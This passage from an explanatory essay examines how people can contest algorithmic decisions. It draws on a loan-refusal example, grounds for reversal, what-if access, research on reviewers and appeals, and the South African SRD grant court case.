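Most models are wrong in some cases, so an odd explanation justifies reviewing the file but not reversing the decision. The counterfactual income of 2,700 would have given the applicant a reason for that review, and the payslip would then have proved the mistake.

### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversing a decision:

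| Evidence | What somebody must show | Who holds it | What the lender can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree | A fair sample of models from the same process gives both answers | The lender | The model in use is better than the others, or somebody picked the sample to suit one side |
| Wrong input data | The true value, and that it changes the outcome | The applicant has proof of the true value; the lender has the recorded value and the model | The proof is unreliable, or the outcome stays the same |
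| Relevant facts that the model ignored | A fact outside the model's inputs that is strong enough to change the outcome | Usually the applicant | The fact is unproved, or too weak |

An applicant can't retrain the lender's model, so she can't produce evidence of disagreement between models herself. The lender may object that retraining is expensive, since every model in the sample has to meet the same standards of accuracy and fairness as the one in use.

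When 12 retrained models refuse a loan applicant and eight approve her, at least 40% of them are wrong. That doesn't seem enough to reverse the refusal. The same 40% would apply if 12 models had approved her and eight had refused, and nobody would take away her loan for that reason. Reversing the refusal would also mean siding with the minority of the models. But the split does justify having a person look for more evidence instead of letting one model's output settle the case.

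The scores behind the split matter too. Suppose all 20 models put her risk close to 20%, between 18% and 22%. At 20%, the lender expects to lose 0.8 units whether it approves her (20% of four units) or refuses her (80% of one unit), so it can give her the benefit of the doubt at almost no extra cost. If the scores run from 5% to 45%, they differ too much to show what kind of borrower she is, and further documents might settle it.

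Wrong data make a much stronger case. The applicant's payslip shows 2,100 for 1 to 15 June. With her payslip for the second half of the month, she can prove an income of 4,200. The lender's model then gives 12%, which is below the lender's limit of 20%, so she can get the refusal overturned under the lender's own rule without an accuracy figure, chart or prompt. As Freiesleben and colleagues point out, a lender that disputed the 12% would be questioning the model it relies on.

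The lender can still check that the payslips are genuine, or show that the correction would not change the decision. For example, if her true income were 2,400, her risk would still be above 21%, so she would be entitled to an accurate file but not to the loan.

People will report errors that hurt them but may keep quiet about errors that help them. The framework compares all of a person's recorded data with her true data, not just the field she complains about. So the lender may reasonably recheck her debts too, and if it had missed one that raised her risk to 22%, the refusal would stand. The lender should recheck only the inputs it used the first time, so that it doesn't go looking for new excuses to refuse her.

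A person can also challenge a decision with evidence that the model didn't consider, even if the model was right about everything in the file. The paper gives an example from human decisions, in which a professor accuses a student of cheating and the student produces drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. In the loan case, the man with a 30% risk might have a signed contract for a permanent job that starts next month. The lender's model has no field for that, so nobody can enter it and get a new score. He has to negotiate with an employee and persuade them that the contract brings his risk below 20%.

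The lender should listen to him because of an old principle in philosophy, the *principle of total evidence*, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that ideal models with more evidence make no more wrong decisions than ideal models with less. As a claim about the number of mistakes, however, it holds in general only at a threshold of 50%. Take 200 people with a 15% risk, all of whom the invented lender approves. Further evidence divides them into 100 people with a risk of 5% and 100 with a risk of 25%, and the lender now refuses the second group:

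| | Defaults | Good borrowers refused | Wrong decisions | Cost, if a default costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| After | 5 | 75 | 80 | 95 |

The lender makes more mistakes but loses less money, so the principle still holds if the lender weighs its mistakes by what they cost. But more evidence can also lead it to refuse more people who would have repaid.

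Some decisions are wrong even though no evidence available at the time could show it. Suppose a lender refuses a man a loan because everything known about him suggests that he will default. If he then wins the lottery and would have repaid the loan, the refusal was a mistake.

### Complaints about the rule itself

These grounds all hold a lender to its own principles. This is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender can hardly reject its own rule in a negotiation. But it doesn't help somebody who thinks the rule is wrong. If the man with a 30% risk has no new facts, he can only argue that a 20% limit is too strict, and the framework excludes such arguments by design.

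It also sets discrimination aside. A model can rely on sex or race because it helps to predict the outcome, and its decisions would then count as epistemically correct. An audit that tests each decision can provide the missing evidence. In one case that Barach works through, a system rejected a woman who scored 28 out of 100. Rescored with her sex, age group and race set to those of the favoured groups, she got 66 and would have advanced. (The data come from a census, and a high income stands in for passing the screening.)

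That result is much better evidence than the accompanying explanation. The explanation comes from a simpler formula fitted to the system's scores, and it attributes about 21.5 points to the three characteristics, although changing them moved the score by 38. An earlier version of the method ranked cases by how much of the explanation came from protected characteristics, and it did worse than chance at finding the affected decisions. A characteristic can dominate the explanation for someone whose score is so far below the threshold that the characteristic made no difference to the outcome.

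The audit flagged 8% of decisions, but fewer than 1% were rejections that would have become approvals. The others were approvals that would have become rejections, and the people who received them are unlikely to complain. A reviewer could find half of the harmed candidates by reading 1% of the files, but had to read 34% to find four fifths of them.

Reversing every flagged decision would have raised the impact ratio for women from 0.08 to 0.45, still well below 0.80, the usual American threshold for fairness. A gap would have remained because education and working hours also differ between the groups. Someone who objects to those criteria has to challenge the system's decision rule rather than individual decisions.

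Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume both sides want the right answer. A lender usually does, because it wants good borrowers, but an organisation that saves money with every refusal may not. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate in that case.

Even an honest lender can't reopen a case every month because someone has thought of another argument. A time limit for appeals and a rule that a second review requires new evidence both seem fair, as long as the time limit starts only when the applicant has seen the data the lender used. Otherwise, she could run out of time before she learned about the 2,100.

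### Letting people query the model

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend *what-if access*, which lets a person enter a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's estimate for each. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a similar right that people could use before hiring a lawyer or going to court, without the company revealing how its model works.

What-if access could help the applicant even if the lender told her nothing about her file. Suppose she enters her income of 4,200, her debts and her missed payment in a blank online form from the lender, and it returns an approval. If the form uses the same model and rule as the original decision, at least one value on file must differ from what she typed. But if she had to upload the payslip instead, the language model would probably enter 2,100 again and she would get another refusal.

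In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the data would have changed the result. This comes close to what-if access, but the company chooses which change to describe. Freiesleben and colleagues say that European law arguably already gives people what-if access as part of their right to an explanation.

A fraudster could use the form to find the lowest income that qualifies for a loan and forge a payslip to match, and a competitor with enough queries could copy the model. The lender can reduce both risks by allowing only a few queries, accepting them only after a decision, and requiring documents before it changes that decision. Stewart proposes that licensed representatives run the queries in high-risk fields.

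Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the 120 that had ended by the time of the study, people who had obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), while people without it succeeded in one of 11 (9%).

The gap probably overstates the effect of access. Stewart says selection almost certainly explains much of it, since the people who get evidence may be those with stronger cases. In borderline cases, claimants who could make a specific, testable allegation counted as having partial access, and those with only a general complaint counted as having none. This adds to the problem because a specific allegation is more likely to succeed anyway. One person also did all the classifying.

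Access isn't always enough. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access and still lost, because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability. Stewart describes another kind of failure, in which a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't update the record.

### Whether reviewers and applicants spot mistakes

A reviewer can act on this evidence only if she notices it, and experiments on people who work with AI advice are discouraging. In Buijsman's examples, people judging hotel reviews usually kept their own answer when a far more accurate system disagreed, while recruiters with the better assistant apparently stopped making an effort. An appeals officer could likewise override good scores or accept bad ones.

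Neither experiment tested appeals, where the reviewer at least knows that somebody objects. Both also required difficult judgements. Reading the dates on a payslip is easy, so the applicant's reviewer is likely to do well if she opens it. So it is sensible that Colorado's definition of human review requires reviewers to consider the available primary evidence.

Buijsman concedes that current explanations barely help reviewers in most experiments. Explanations may also reduce the number of cases that reach a reviewer. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* announced a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation,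 and a third got no explanation.

On a seven-point scale, people's intention to appeal averaged 5.26 when they received no explanation, 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked, and 4.33 when the recommendation was explained. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 with an explanation. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling respected.

The announcement presents this as good news for courts, and it is if the rulings are right. But the reported results don't distinguish sound rulings from mistaken ones, so explanations may discourage justified appeals as much as hopeless ones. People may also act differently after a real loss than they say they would in an imagined case. Still, the result is a reason to worry about the applicant's refusal letter. The explanation "Income insufficient for the amount requested" could persuade her not to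 appeal without giving her anything she could check.

### An appeal that barred new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how an appeal can exclude the evidence that matters. The grant began in May 2020 for adults who can't support themselves, and about 8 million people now receive 370 rand a month (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Applicants' income must be no more than 624 rand a month, which software checks against their bank accounts and several government databases.

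The database check may rely on out-of-date records, and the bank check can treat any deposit as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf.

Someone in that position needs to explain the deposit, but the rules for appeals didn't allow it. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) of the High Court in Pretoria recounts that people who appealed "may not submit any evidence or information" that they hadn't provided with their application. The online application form accepted only the information it asked for. An applicant therefore couldn't prove that the data were wrong or add a fact that the software had ignored.

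The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow and should become a full rehearing with new evidence. The National Treasury defended the bank check partly by arguing that a wider appeal could correct its mistakes. Judge Twala ordered the word "not" deleted after "may", which turned the ban on new evidence into permission to consider it. The judgment also struck down the bank and database checks and defined income as money people regularly receive from work, business or investments. A wider appeal alone would have left hungry people waiting too long for a decision.

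The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that a lawyer for the state argued that rejected applicants learn the reason and can correct the relevant database, which the appeal tribunal then checks again. That could help a man whom a database still lists as employed, but not a woman whose bank statement correctly shows a deposit that was a loan, because her record contains no error to correct.

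Counsel for the organisations that brought the case said that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail. The government can't use that failure rate as evidence that the refusals were right, because repeating the same check on the same data will nearly always give the same answer. The rate doesn't establish how many refusals were wrong either, since people who don't qualify also appeal. An auditor could estimate that number by taking a random sample of 300 failed appeals, letting those people explain their deposits, and counting how many qualify.

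The state's strongest argument is about scale and fraud. Its lawyers said that the online system reaches 15 million people a month, which staff could never do, and that the checks keep out people who aren't entitled to the money. Spending 15 minutes on each of a million appeals a month would take 250,000 hours, the work of about 1,600 full-time employees. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but held that they must be reasonable and fair, and that the government may not use them to reduce the number of eligible people who get the grant. An agency worried about fraud could ask for proof of the disputed deposit instead of banning all new evidence, which also stops honest people from correcting mistakes.

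The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November. Damons reports that the government has put its plan for a permanent replacement on hold until the court rules.
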